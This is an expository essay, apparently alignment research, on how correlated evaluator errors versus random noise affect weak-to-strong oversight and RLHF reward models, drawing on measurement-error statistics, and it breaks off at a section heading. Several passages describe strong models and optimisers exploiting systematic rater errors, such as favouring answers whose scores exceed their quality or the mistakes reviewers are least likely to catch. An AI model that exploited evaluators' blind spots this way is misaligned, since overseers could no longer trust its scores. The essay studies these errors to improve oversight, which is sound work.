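# Correlated evaluator errors and random noise in weak-to-strong oversight

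## Feedback as a measurement with error

In weak-to-strong oversight, people or AI models supervise a model that is more capable than they are at the task. They mostly do this by scoring an answer, marking it right or wrong, or picking the better of two, and developers train the model on these judgements. The judgements contain mistakes, so they resemble readings from an imperfect instrument. The statistical theory of such readings, which is more than a century old, classifies mistakes by whether they are correlated with the quality of the thing measured, some other feature of it, the mistakes of other instruments, or nothing at all.

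### How judgements train a model

An evaluator is any person or model that judges answers, and a label is the judgment it reports. Developers can train a model directly on labels by adjusting it until its outputs match them, for instance until it flags the same code as unsafe that the evaluators did. Labels can also act through a second model, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a core part of training assistants such as ChatGPT. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) describes how developers using RLHF reinforce what evaluators rate highly and penalise what they rate poorly.

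*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) divides RLHF into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on selected examples of good responses. Raters then compare pairs of outputs, and their choices train a reward model, which scores any response with a single number that predicts how much raters would like it. Finally, the language model learns to produce responses with high scores, while a penalty keeps it from drifting far from where it started.

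Reward models usually learn scores from raters' choices using the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, if one answer scores d points more than another, the probability that a rater prefers it is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which is 50% for equal scores, 73% for a gap of one point and 95% for a gap of three. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. Reward models can also learn from feedback on single answers. *CleanRM* (2026), for example, uses clicks and likes, which users supply through normal use of a product. In either case, the reward model learns about quality only through the labels.

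Feedback works while evaluators can tell good answers from bad ones. Burns and colleagues consider an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, where nobody can reliably judge whether the code is safe to run or does what the user wanted. The evaluator is then weaker than the model. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) states that supervision of a task beyond the supervisor's ability can be noisy, incomplete or systematically wrong. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn that human biases can produce systematic errors when people check models more capable than themselves.

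In this setting, the evaluator is the supervisor and the stronger model it trains is the student. Burns and colleagues, who studied the problem by training large models on labels from small ones, described two possible outcomes. The student might imitate the supervisor, mistakes included, because it is trained to reproduce the supervisor's labels. Or the labels might merely elicit the student's existing knowledge of the task, in which case it could outperform its supervisor. They call the second outcome weak-to-strong generalization.

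### True value, label and error

Y is the true value of an answer, meaning the quality or correctness the evaluator is supposed to judge. S is the label, and X is the set of covariates, which are observable features of the case other than its true value, such as the answer's length or tone.

The notation assumes that a true value, Y, exists. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, states the same assumption openly: outputs have a quality that someone could know in theory, even if nobody can see it immediately. In epidemiology, *Reflection on modern methods* (Van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold, 2020) also starts from "Observation = Truth + Error" and requires an agreed underlying reality behind the observation. Some feedback may have no such reality behind it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe a preference label as "a situated record of comparative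 judgment", and they review work that treats disagreement between raters as information about the raters' perspectives. The question of which of two poems is more moving seems to have no true answer of this kind, and "error" has no clear meaning there until someone decides whose taste counts. But whether a proof is valid or a program leaks data does have a true answer, even if the evaluator has no means of finding it, and weak-to-strong oversight is most worrying in these cases.

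Given a true value, any label splits into three parts:

S = Y + b(X, Y) + u

The term b(X, Y) is the systematic error, the average difference between the evaluator's label and the true value Y across cases with covariates X and that true value. The term u is the remaining error, which averages to zero. Suppose a grader marks out of ten, and a long answer is worth 6. If the grader gives long answers of that quality 7.2 on average, b is 1.2. If the grader gives this one 8, u is 0.8.

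Yes/no labels fit the same scheme, with Y and S equal to 1 for good and 0 for bad. *CleanRM* allows two error rates, one for good answers that receive bad feedback and one for bad answers that receive good feedback, and both can vary from case to case. Then b is the negative of the first rate for a good answer and equals the second rate for a bad one.

How much of the error counts as systematic depends on what X contains. If a grader favours answers in a confident tone but nobody has recorded tone, the resulting error is counted as noise in u, although it would recur on every confident answer. This matters in the weak-to-strong setting because the bias is unknown, and, as Burns and colleagues point out, most methods for removing bias from training data assume that it is known.

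### Kinds of error, with examples from grading

Random error is the benign, idealized case. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* (Keogh and White, 2014) gives the standard definition under the name "classical error". The errors have mean zero and constant spread, are independent of the true value and of the other variables in the analysis, and are unrelated across repeated measurements. A grader makes errors of this kind if they give an answer worth 7 a 6 one afternoon and an 8 the next morning, for no reason connected with the answer. Real graders may be more erratic on some answers than on others. Keogh and White treat that as a separate case, in which the errors still average to zero but their spread changes with the true value.

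The average error can also depend on the true value. Nab, van Smeden and colleagues (2021), in *mecor*, write the measured value as θ₀ + θ₁Y + U, where θ₀ shifts every measurement by the same amount, θ₁ stretches or squeezes the scale, and U is noise. In the notation above, b = θ₀ + (θ₁ − 1)Y. A cautious grader might have θ₀ = 2.5 and θ₁ = 0.5. An answer worth 9 then gets 7 on average, an answer worth 1 gets 3, and only an answer worth 5 gets the correct score on average. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, call this pattern centrality, and give the example of a rater who uses only 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale. They distinguish it from severity, which is marking everything down regardless of quality and corresponds to a negative θ₀ and θ₁ = 1.

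Measurement error is differential when it differs between the groups being compared. *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (VanderWeele and Li, 2018) defines error in an outcome as non-differential if the measurement is independent of group, given the true outcome and the measured covariates. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct answers, whatever their tone, but accepts 40% of confident wrong answers and 10% of hesitant wrong ones. A comparison of a confident model with a hesitant one will then favor the confident one, because its false-positive rate is higher.

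Whether an error is differential depends on both the grader and the comparison. If two models are equally confident, a grader's bias toward confident answers favours neither. An error that seems harmless can also become differential because of how answers are assigned to raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that a difference in severity between raters can look like a difference in quality between two equally good models. This will happen if the harsh rater grades all of one model's answers.

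Shared error is error that several evaluators make on the same cases. For example, five graders who learned the same outdated rule will all mark down the same up-to-date answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, finds that language models used as judges make "the same mistakes on the same items", and *CARE* (2026) traces such mistakes to hidden factors that affect all the judges at once, such as verbosity or formality. The idea is not new to statistics, and *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* treats it as a standing problem in studies that have to reconstruct the doses people received. *JABER* (2026) stresses that when judges agree, the label may be right or the judges may share a bias, and the votes alone can't distinguish the two.

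### Three senses of "correlated"

Writers on oversight often call evaluators' errors "correlated" without saying with what. They may mean the true value, a covariate, or someone else's errors, either those of other evaluators or those of the model under evaluation. An error can be correlated in only one of these senses. To illustrate with an invented example, suppose four graders mark the same four answers out of ten.

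| Answer | True value | Length | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C | Grader D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | long | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | short | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | long | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | short | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Each of the four graders misses every answer by exactly one point, and each grader's average mark is 6, the true average. By the usual measures of accuracy, the four are equally good.

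Grader A's errors depend on the true value. A marks good answers one point too low and poor ones one point too high, whatever their length, so the gap between them shrinks from 4 points to 2. Grader B's errors depend on a covariate, length. B marks long answers one point too high and short ones one point too low at both levels of quality, so the average gap between good and poor answers is still 4 points. Graders C and D confer before they mark and make the same errors, so D's marks add nothing to C's. Suppose that these shared errors are unrelated to quality or length and would form a different pattern on another four answers. The errors of A, B and C are uncorrelated with one another.

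Combinations are common in practice. If a whole panel grades like A, its errors correlate with the true value and therefore with each other. But a purely severe grader, who takes one point off everything, makes a perfectly systematic error that correlates with nothing, because it is constant. Two such graders still share an error, and averaging their marks doesn't remove it.

A grader's errors can be correlated with those of the model being evaluated, even if they are not correlated with other graders' errors. Suppose a grader and a model both learned physics from a book with a wrong formula. The model uses the formula and the grader approves, but a second grader who used another book would object. The first grader's error will still normally be correlated with the true value, since the answers that the grader overrates are worse for containing the mistake. Shared errors are a greater concern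 when models judge models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) lists self-enhancement, a judge's preference for its own output, among the known biases of language model judges. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that shared weights, data and training may make the work of AI research agents more correlated than that of human researchers.

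### What it can mean to scale oversight

The word "scale" is just as vague. An organisation can scale up its oversight in four ways, each of which may shrink b, u, both or neither. Shrinking an error here means reducing its effect on the trained model or on the final verdict, since later steps can't change existing labels.

More labels can mean labels on more cases or repeated labels on the same ones. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* distinguishes systematic error, which would persist even in an infinitely large study, from random error, which a larger study reduces. Oversight requires knowing how fast the random error u shrinks at the numbers of labels people can afford, and whether the systematic error b stays constant as labels are added.

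Adding evaluators brings in different people or models, each with its own b. Some of these biases may offset each other, as when one grader likes long answers and another likes short ones. The more of b the evaluators share, the less of it disappears, and the same is true of u.

A stronger student receives the same labels but may learn different things from them. It may disregard mistakes that conflict with what it already knows, but it is also good at finding patterns, and systematic errors have a pattern. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) argues that some flaws in feedback are attractive targets for learning because a simple but undesirable rule, such as agreeing with the user, accounts for so many of the labels. It is therefore unclear whether a stronger student would disregard the systematic error b or reproduce it more exactly.

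Harder optimisation searches more thoroughly for outputs that score well, so it favours answers whose scores exceed their quality. Bowkis and colleagues expect training for human approval to leave behind mainly the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. If so, the bias b could grow as the search goes on. Once a reward model has learned some of the noise u in its training labels, it gives the same answer the same wrong score every time, which an optimiser can exploit as readily as a bias.

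### The claim to be tested

The thesis is that correlated errors are a worse threat than random noise when weaker evaluators supervise a stronger model, because the usual ways of scaling up oversight reduce random noise (u) but leave correlated errors (b) unchanged or amplify them.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early and extreme version of the argument in his list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. He wrote that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors" (quoted in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*). On this view, a model that learned human feedback perfectly would also learn the errors, and maximising what it had learned would be fatal. A post from the UK AI Security Institute, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, makes a more limited distinction. An oversight procedure that consults people can overcome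 noise in their answers by sampling enough of them, but if people are systematically wrong about a question, the procedure has to ask different questions.

The claim could fail in several ways. A bias that is the same for every answer drops out when an evaluator compares two of them. A small bias b may do less harm than a large random error u if there are few labels. A strong student may not reproduce its supervisor's bias, or the biases of a varied panel may largely cancel. More data also may not remove the effect of noise. Van Smeden and colleagues list as a myth the belief that large numbers of observations compensate for measurement error, even when the errors average to zero. Their warning mostly concerns error in a variable used to predict something else, whereas a label is usually what a model learns to predict.

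## Errors in numerical scores: when more labels help and when they do not

Whether more labels correct measurement error depends on where the error enters the analysis and what it is correlated with. Regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with one or more predictors, is the simplest case. When a student learns to predict an evaluator's numerical scores, the score S is the outcome and the answer's features X are the predictors.

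### What the student converges to

A student trained to minimise its squared prediction error does best by predicting, for each kind of answer, the average score that the evaluator gives to answers of that kind. Statisticians write this average as E[S|X], the expected value of S given X. Since S = Y + b(X, Y) + u, and u averages to zero,

E[S|X] = E[Y|X] + E[b(X, Y)|X]

With more labels, the student's predictions get closer to the right-hand side of this equation, which is the true average quality plus the average systematic error. That sum doesn't depend on the number of labels. The grader who overrates long answers gives those worth 6 an average score of 7.2, and a student trained on a million of that grader's scores will still predict 7.2 for them.

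The slope of a fitted straight line, the rise in predicted score per unit of X, behaves the same way. It equals cov(S, X)/var(X), the covariance of the score and the feature divided by the variance of the feature. Because S is Y plus the error, the learned slope is the true slope plus the slope from regressing the error on X. This second slope is zero when the error is uncorrelated with X. When the error rises with X, the learned slope is too high by the size of the second slope.

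*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) describes this problem in medical prediction. A model meant to find people at risk of diabetes has to learn from recorded diagnoses, because the data do not include who truly has the disease. If the gap between diagnosis and disease is correlated with a predictor, the model's errors can be too.

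The equation assumes that the student is trained to minimise squared error and is flexible enough to fit the averages. Minimising absolute error would instead lead the student towards the median score, and lopsided noise can shift the median even if the noise averages to zero.

### Random error in the scores

If a score is the true value plus purely random error, the errors average to zero and the student converges to the truth as labels are added. *simulation to understand measurement error in regression* (2024) explains that even perfect scores would scatter around the fitted line, and random error only adds to the scatter.

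Random noise in the scores makes estimates less precise. Let R be the reliability of the scores, the share of their variance that reflects real differences in quality. A study that needs N cases with perfect measurement needs N/R cases with noisy scores. *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials* (Nab, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) gives this rule for clinical trials. At a reliability of 0.5, doubling the number of cases makes up for the noise.

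Nab and colleagues based their simulations on a real trial of iron supplements in pregnancy, in which women who took the supplement had haemoglobin levels 6.9 grams per litre higher than those who took a placebo. They simulated 50,000 smaller trials with 54 patients in each group. With perfect measurement, about 20% of the trials failed to detect the effect. When they added random error to the haemoglobin readings, the average estimate stayed at about 6.9, but 38% of the trials missed the effect. The variance of the estimates rose by about 55%, so restoring the original precision would have required about 84 patients per group.

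An organisation can increase precision by labelling more cases or by collecting more labels on each case, but the two are not equivalent. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) split labelling error into parts due to the item, the annotator and variation between sessions, for instance from fatigue. They found evidence of all three in a dataset of language inference judgements. Having the same annotator label the same item repeatedly averages out only the session part.

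Suppose one grader's item errors and session errors each have a standard deviation of 1, and neither is related to the features of interest. If the grader scores a thousand different answers once each, the average error has a variance of 2/1,000, or 0.002. Scoring a hundred answers ten times each gives a variance of (1 + 0.1)/100, or 0.011, more than five times as much. Neither approach reduces the grader's constant tendency to score too high or too low.

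### Random error in a predictor

A student normally reads the same answer that the evaluator read, so its predictors contain no measurement error. But labels can also serve as predictors, as when a developer uses graders' scores to forecast how often code will fail in use. Random error in the scores then multiplies the slope by

var(X) / (var(X) + var(error))

where X is now the true quality behind the score. This shrinking towards zero is attenuation. If the noise has as much variance as true quality, the estimated slope is half the true slope, and more data only produce a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Part of the reason, according to *simulation to understand measurement error in regression*, is that the noise spreads the points out horizontally and leaves their heights unchanged, which flattens the line.

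Noise does more harm in a control variable. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a grader favours long answers. Good answers tend to be longer, so the developer controls for quality using a second grader's scores. If those scores are noisy, controlling for them removes only part of the effect of quality, and the estimated effect of length includes some of the rest.

For example, suppose quality and length each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The first grader's scores depend only on quality, apart from random error, and the second grader's reliability is 0.5. If the noise in the two sets of scores is independent, the regression converges to a weight of 0.29 on length. The developer would wrongly conclude that the first grader was biased, and marking more answers would make them more confident in that conclusion.

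Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, both of which rise in hot weather. An imaginary analyst controls for people's ratings of the heat, which have a reliability of 0.4, instead of the recorded temperature. Ice cream sales falsely predicted deaths in 92% of 10,000 simulated datasets of 120 observations each. In other settings with the same reliability, they calculated a false-positive rate of 19% for 300 cases and 76% for 30,000, although the correlations in the larger dataset were only half as strong.

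*Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (Zoh, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) shows that when only the control's reliability changes, the false association grows steadily as the control gets noisier. This corrects one of Westfall and Yarkoni's results, that a moderately reliable control can do more harm than a very unreliable one. Their result came from assuming that the predictor and the control were equally reliable.

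Noise can also distort a real effect in either direction. Brakenhoff, van Smeden and colleagues (2018), in *Random measurement error*, added random error to data on 7,395 patients with vascular disease. The estimated effect of systolic blood pressure on later cardiovascular events shrank when they added the error to one control variable, diastolic pressure, and grew when they added it to another, the ratio of ankle to arm blood pressure.

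More data therefore overcome random noise when a student learns to predict the labels, but not when someone uses the labels as predictors or controls, as audits of evaluators often do.

### Errors that depend on the true value

Consider a grader whose scores follow S = θ₀ + θ₁Y + u, and suppose that true quality changes with a feature X as Y = α + βX + ε. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

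S = (θ₀ + θ₁α) + θ₁βX + (θ₁ε + u)

The constant θ₀ changes only the intercept, so a uniformly harsh or generous grader does not distort the slope. The stretch factor θ₁ multiplies the slope β. When Nab and colleagues made all the haemoglobin readings 5% too high (θ₁ = 1.05), the average estimated effect rose from 6.9 to 7.2. If β is zero, θ₁β is also zero, so this kind of error can't create an effect where none exists. It also can't reverse a real effect while θ₁ is positive.

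A squeezed scale therefore does little harm if only the order of the answers matters. The cautious grader with θ₁ = 0.5 still ranks better answers higher on average. But the squeeze makes random noise more damaging, because restoring the scale means dividing the scores by θ₁, which multiplies the noise variance by 1/θ₁², or 4 for this grader. The squeeze also matters when a developer combines the scores with a separate measurement, such as a cost penalty, because quality then gets only half its proper weight.

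Economists have looked for this pattern in data where they could check people's reports. *Measurement Error in Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Labor Market Surveys* (Bound, Brown and colleagues, 1989) compared the earnings reported by workers at a large manufacturing company, 418 of them in the first round of interviews, with the company's detailed records. The errors were negatively correlated with true earnings, so reported earnings rose less than one-for-one with true earnings. As a result, estimates of how other factors affect earnings could be 10 to 17% too low, which corresponds to a θ₁ between 0.83 and 0.90. Random error, the textbook assumption, would have caused no bias. A later survey of validation studies, *Measurement error in survey data* (Bound, Brown and Mathiowetz, 2001), also found that errors were often negatively correlated with the true values.

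The θ₁ formula also assumes that the error is unrelated to X once the true value is known. This assumption failed in the company data. In 1986 the errors rose with schooling, so an extra year of education appeared to raise earnings by about 2.5%, compared with 1.8% in the records. In 1982 the main distortion was in the estimated effect of years with the company, which appeared to raise earnings by 1.1% a year instead of 1.4%.

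Bound and colleagues traced much of the difference to unemployment in 1982. Workers who had been unemployed for part of the year tended to overreport their earnings, perhaps because they reported a typical year's pay. These workers had usually been with the company for less time. A correction based on one year's errors would therefore have been wrong for the other. Graders' errors could also shift when the mix of answers or the graders' working conditions change.

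### Errors that differ between groups

Now let X mark two groups, such as a placebo group (0) and a treatment group (1), or the answers of two models. If the evaluator's constant and stretch factor are θ₀₀ and θ₁₀ in group 0, and θ₀₁ and θ₁₁ in group 1, the estimated difference between the groups converges to

(θ₀₁ − θ₀₀) + (θ₁₁ − θ₁₀)α + θ₁₁β

Here α is the true average in group 0 and β is the true difference. The first two terms together are the gap between the scores the evaluator would give to cases worth α in the two groups. They do not contain β, so they remain when there is no true difference.

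Nab and colleagues simulated this by making the haemoglobin readings 5% too high in the supplement group only. The average estimated effect rose from 6.9 to 13.3. The formula gives almost the same result. The placebo group's average haemoglobin was 120 grams per litre, so the estimate should converge to (1.05 − 1) × 120 + 1.05 × 6.9 = 6 + 7.2 = 13.2. The 6 comes from the measurement error alone, so it would appear even if the supplement had no effect.

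In the simulations with biased readings and no true effect, 48% of trials found a significant effect, when the test should allow only 5%. Quadrupling the number of patients would halve the standard error and raise the false-positive rate to about 97%. When the effect was real, only 0.1% of trials missed it, compared with about 20% under perfect measurement. Someone who looked only at how often trials detected real effects would therefore have preferred the biased readings.

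An error of 5% distorted the result so much because the average, 120, was large compared with the effect. On a ten-point scale with an average of 6, the same error would add only 0.3 points to the score of either the weaker or the stronger group.

Errors can also offset each other. *Effects of differential measurement error in self-reported diet* (Aaby and Siddique, 2021) took its error estimates from a trial of ways to prevent high blood pressure, in which 744 participants reported what they ate and gave urine samples that measured their sodium intake. The true effect of treatment was −0.25 on a logarithmic scale, a 22% reduction in sodium. Participants' reports reflected only about a third of true differences in intake, which alone would have shrunk the effect to about −0.08. But treated participants also underreported more than the others. Putting all the estimates into the paper's formula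 gives about −0.26, which is close to the truth by accident. In one of the paper's scenarios, a slightly larger difference in reporting between the groups produced an apparent reduction of 32%. An evaluator that gets one comparison right may therefore still be badly biased.

Scoring errors that depend on a covariate do not bias a comparison between groups that are balanced on that covariate. Nab and colleagues simulated a trial with the same share of men in each group and readings that were slightly too high for men only, and the average estimate was 6.89. A grader's bias towards long answers would still affect a student trained on its scores, because the training answers differ in length.

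### Best guesses

Even a conscientious evaluator can make errors that more labels do not remove. Hyslop and Imbens (2000) suggest in a working paper that people who know they are unsure of a value may report their best estimate of it. The error in such a report is uncorrelated with the report itself but correlated with the true value. The published version, *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error* (Hyslop and Imbens, 2001), shows that this reverses the usual rules for regression. Best-guess error in a predictor causes no bias, but in the outcome it biases the estimated slope towards zero.

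Suppose the quality of a program is Y = A + B, where A is how well it does its job and B is how secure it is. A and B are independent, and B averages to zero. An evaluator who can judge A but knows nothing about B minimizes its squared error by reporting S = A, and this score is right on average. But a regression of S on A and B gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 0, whatever the sample size. A student trained on these scores would learn to ignore security when predicting them, even if it could detect every security flaw.

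A summary of the evaluator's accuracy could hide this. If A has a variance of 3 and B a variance of 1, regressing S on Y gives a slope of 0.75, which makes the evaluator appear to compress the scale slightly. Correcting the scores by dividing them by 0.75 would raise the weight on A to 1.33 and leave the weight on B at zero.

Nalewaik (2008), in *Lack of Signal Error (LoSE) and Implications for OLS Regression*, covers the intermediate cases. If the guesser's information captures 30% of the variation in a feature, the feature's estimated slope is 30% of its true value. The first official estimates of GDP growth, for example, come out before much of the data is available. When Nalewaik related growth to stock prices, these estimates gave a combined effect about two-thirds as large as the revised ones did. Best-guess error also reduces the scatter around the fitted line, which makes the results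 look more precise than they would with the true values, so labels that miss an entire aspect of quality can look unusually free of noise.

The errors in the earnings reports seem to fall between those of best guesses and random errors. When earnings are used to predict something else, pure best guesses would not bias the estimated effect of earnings, while the random-error formula implied that the estimate would be 15 to 30% too small. Bound and colleagues put the likely underestimate at 8 to 24%.

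### When bias outweighs noise

Suppose a grader's scores are S = Y + 0.5Z + u, where Y is the true quality of an answer, Z is its length in standard deviations from the average, and u is random error with a standard deviation of 1. True quality does not depend on length, and the student can observe everything that determines it. The correct weight on length is therefore zero, but as the number of labels n grows, the student's weight converges to 0.5, with a standard error of about 1/√n.

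| Labels | Weight the student converges to | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.48 to 0.52 |

Collecting a hundred times as many labels makes the estimate ten times more precise, but it does not move the estimate's average any closer to zero. The 0.5 is an invented figure, and how strongly real graders favour length would have to be measured.

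The expected squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance, b² + σ²/n, where b is the bias in the estimate and σ²/n is the contribution of noise. The two are equal when

n = σ²/b²

In the length example, the crossover comes at only 4 labels. It would come at 100 labels if the bias were 0.1, and at 10,000 if the bias were 0.01. Past the crossover, even unlimited labels could reduce the root mean squared error by less than 30%.

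A biased evaluator can be the better choice when labels are few. With n labels, the length-biased grader has an expected squared error of 0.25 + 1/n, while an unbiased grader whose random errors have a standard deviation of 3 has an expected squared error of 9/n. The two are equal at 32 labels. With fewer labels, the biased grader gives the more accurate weight on average. With 10,000, its typical error is 0.5, compared with 0.03 for the unbiased grader.

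The kind of error matters at least as much as its size. With two equal groups, σ² in the crossover formula is about four times the variance of individual readings within a group. For the more precise readings that Nab and colleagues simulated, a 5% error in both groups produces a bias of about 0.35, which outweighs the noise only in trials of more than about 7,300 patients. If the same 5% error affects only one group, the bias is about 6.3 and outweighs the noise in trials of more than about 21 patients.

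Removing noise without removing bias can also make the reported uncertainty less reliable. In simulated trials of 400 patients with biased readings in one group, the usual 95% confidence interval contained the true effect 41% of the time when readings were very noisy and 0.7% of the time when they were precise. The typical error hardly changed, falling from 7.0 to 6.5 grams per litre, because most of it was bias.

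A student with many weights to learn needs more labels to average out noise. In ordinary regression with p weights and n labels, noise adds about pσ²/n to the average squared error of the predictions, so a bias of b becomes the larger source of error when n exceeds about pσ²/b². For the length bias of 0.5, this crossover comes at about 4,000 labels with 1,000 weights, compared with 4 labels with one weight. Language models have far more parameters, but their training does not estimate each one separately, so the formula does not directly give their crossover point, though noise can remain the larger problem well beyond 4 labels.

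These formulas also assume that random errors can go in either direction, which is not true at the ends of a bounded scale. If a grader makes a careless error on an answer worth 10 out of 10, the score can only be too low, and on an answer worth 0 it can only be too high. Near the ends of a scale, and on every yes/no label, carelessness therefore pulls the average towards the middle, much like a θ₁ below 1.

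## Errors in yes/no labels and pairwise comparisons

Much of the feedback that trains AI models is a yes/no verdict or a choice between two answers. The true value of a yes/no label is always at one end of the scale, so an error can only move the label to the other end. Even careless errors therefore depend on the true value, and strictly random error, which did little harm to numerical scores, can't occur.

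### Sensitivity and specificity

Two numbers describe an evaluator's accuracy on yes/no questions. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that it accepts, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it rejects. If a share r of all answers is good, the evaluator accepts a share of

r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity)

*Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* (Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues, 2022) applies this to a medical test with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. If 10% of patients have the disease, 16% of all patients test positive (7% true cases and 9% false alarms). If 25% have it, the missed cases and false alarms cancel, so the test gives the correct total of 25% while misdiagnosing 15% of patients.

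In the notation used for numerical scores, a yes/no label has θ₀ = 1 − specificity and θ₁ = sensitivity + specificity − 1. For this test θ₁ is 0.6, so differences between groups shrink to 60% of their true size. Suppose an evaluator with the same error rates compares two models, one with 20% good answers and the other with 10%. It will accept 22% of the first model's answers and 16% of the second's, so the gap is six points instead of ten and the ratio is about 1.4 instead of 2. With perfect specificity the ratio would be correct at any sensitivity, because the evaluator would miss the same fraction of good answers from both models.

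### When misclassification does not shrink an effect

When errors are non-differential, meaning that sensitivity and specificity are the same in every group, the direction of the bias depends on which variable contains the errors, what type of variable it is, whether errors in several variables are linked, and what analysis the researcher runs. Gerlach-Wood, Tilling and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research*, call it a common misconception that these errors always bias an effect towards zero. If they did, any effect a researcher found would be a conservative estimate.

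The belief is right, on average, when comparing yes/no outcomes in two groups, but it can be wrong with three or more. Suppose graders rate 300 programs as poor, fair or good, and 100 truly belong in each category. Poor programs fail in use 30% of the time, while fair and good ones both fail 10% of the time. If the graders mistake a quarter of the poor programs for fair ones, regardless of which will fail, the "fair" group contains 125 programs and has a failure rate of 14%. Fair programs then wrongly appear riskier than good ones.

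Linked errors can also make two unrelated traits look associated. Suppose a grader records whether each answer is confident and whether it is correct. Half of the answers are confident, half are correct, and the two traits are unrelated. On a random fifth of the answers, the grader skims and marks the answer as both confident and correct. As a result, 67% of the answers marked confident are also marked correct, compared with 50% of the rest. Neither label's error rates depend on the true value of the other trait, so each label's errors are non-differential when taken alone.

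Even the assumption that error rates are equal may not hold. Goldstein and colleagues consider differential misclassification, where error rates differ between groups, the most defensible default assumption, partly because dividing a continuous quantity into categories can make error rates differ. Suppose a grader passes answers that seem to be worth at least 5 out of 10, and misjudges their worth by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. If one model's bad answers are worth 4.5 and another's are worth 2, the grader passes 31% of the first model's bad answers and about 0.1% of the second's. Its specificity is therefore 69% for the first model and 99.9% for the second, even though it has no bias towards either.

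### Random flips

Let p be the probability that an answer with certain features is good. It can lie between 0 and 1 because the features that the student sees may not settle the matter. If an evaluator reverses each correct verdict with probability ρ, whatever the answer, the share of "yes" labels among answers with those features is

(1 − ρ)p + ρ(1 − p) = (1 − 2ρ)p + ρ

Subtracting one half from both sides gives (1 − 2ρ)(p − ½). So when ρ is below one half, the majority label is the same as it would be without errors, and a student that learns the majority label for each kind of answer learns the right one.

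Flips multiply the majority's margin by 1 − 2ρ but hardly change the variance of the labels when p is near one half. The number of labels needed to detect a margin grows with the inverse square of the margin, so flips increase the number needed by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2ρ)².

| Share of labels flipped | Labels needed, relative to no flips |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 6.3 |
| 40% | 25 |
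| 45% | 100 |

In *Classification with imperfect training labels*, Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018) derived the same factor for a method that classifies a new case by majority vote among the most similar training cases. Random flips multiply the main variance term of its error by 1/(1 − 2ρ)² and leave the main bias term unchanged. The factor understates how many more labels are needed when p is close to 0 or 1. A single clean label would then be enough, but at a flip rate of 20%, a majority vote needs 11 labels to bring the error down to about 1%.

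Some learners do not average out random flips. Linear discriminant analysis, for example, assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points. After random flips, each labelled class is a mixture of two clouds, and the method draws its boundary in the wrong place unless the classes are equally common or the errors happen to offset each other. In an example from Cannings and colleagues, 90% of cases belong to one class and the best possible error rate is 7.0%. With 30% of labels flipped, their formula gives an error rate that approaches 8.6% as the number of labels grows.

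Large neural networks can memorise individual wrong labels. In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) found that an image network trained from start to finish on noisy labels became less accurate as the noise rose. A linear classifier was much more robust when it used features another network had learned without the noisy labels.

### Flip rates that depend on the true verdict

Real evaluators are often too strict or too lenient. Let ρ₁ be the rate at which an evaluator rejects good answers and ρ₀ the rate at which it accepts bad ones, so that ρ₁ = 1 − sensitivity and ρ₀ = 1 − specificity. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed that the majority label is then "yes" when

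p > (½ − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀)

provided that ρ₁ + ρ₀ is less than 1. An evaluator with the error rates of the medical test moves the threshold from one half to two thirds. A lenient evaluator with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 60% moves it down to 20%, so its student will approve code that is 75% likely to be faulty.

Collecting more labels does not move the threshold back. But the shift only affects verdicts on cases where p is between the old threshold and the new one. If the features determine the correct answer in every case, so that p is always 0 or 1, there are no such cases, and the student's verdicts are right as long as ρ₁ and ρ₀ are each below one half. The ranking of cases by p also stays the same, because the share of "yes" labels still rises with p.

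The threshold is simple to correct when the error rates are known. Natarajan and colleagues proved that a student can recover the correct threshold if training weights mistakes on "yes" and "no" labels differently. For the medical test, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. They also constructed a corrected loss function, the penalty that training minimises, whose average over the noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on clean ones. On synthetic data, their methods were more than 88% accurate with 40% of the labels corrupted. Most corrections need the error rates, as *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) points out, and estimating them requires clean labels, repeated labels or further assumptions.

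### Flip rates that depend on the case

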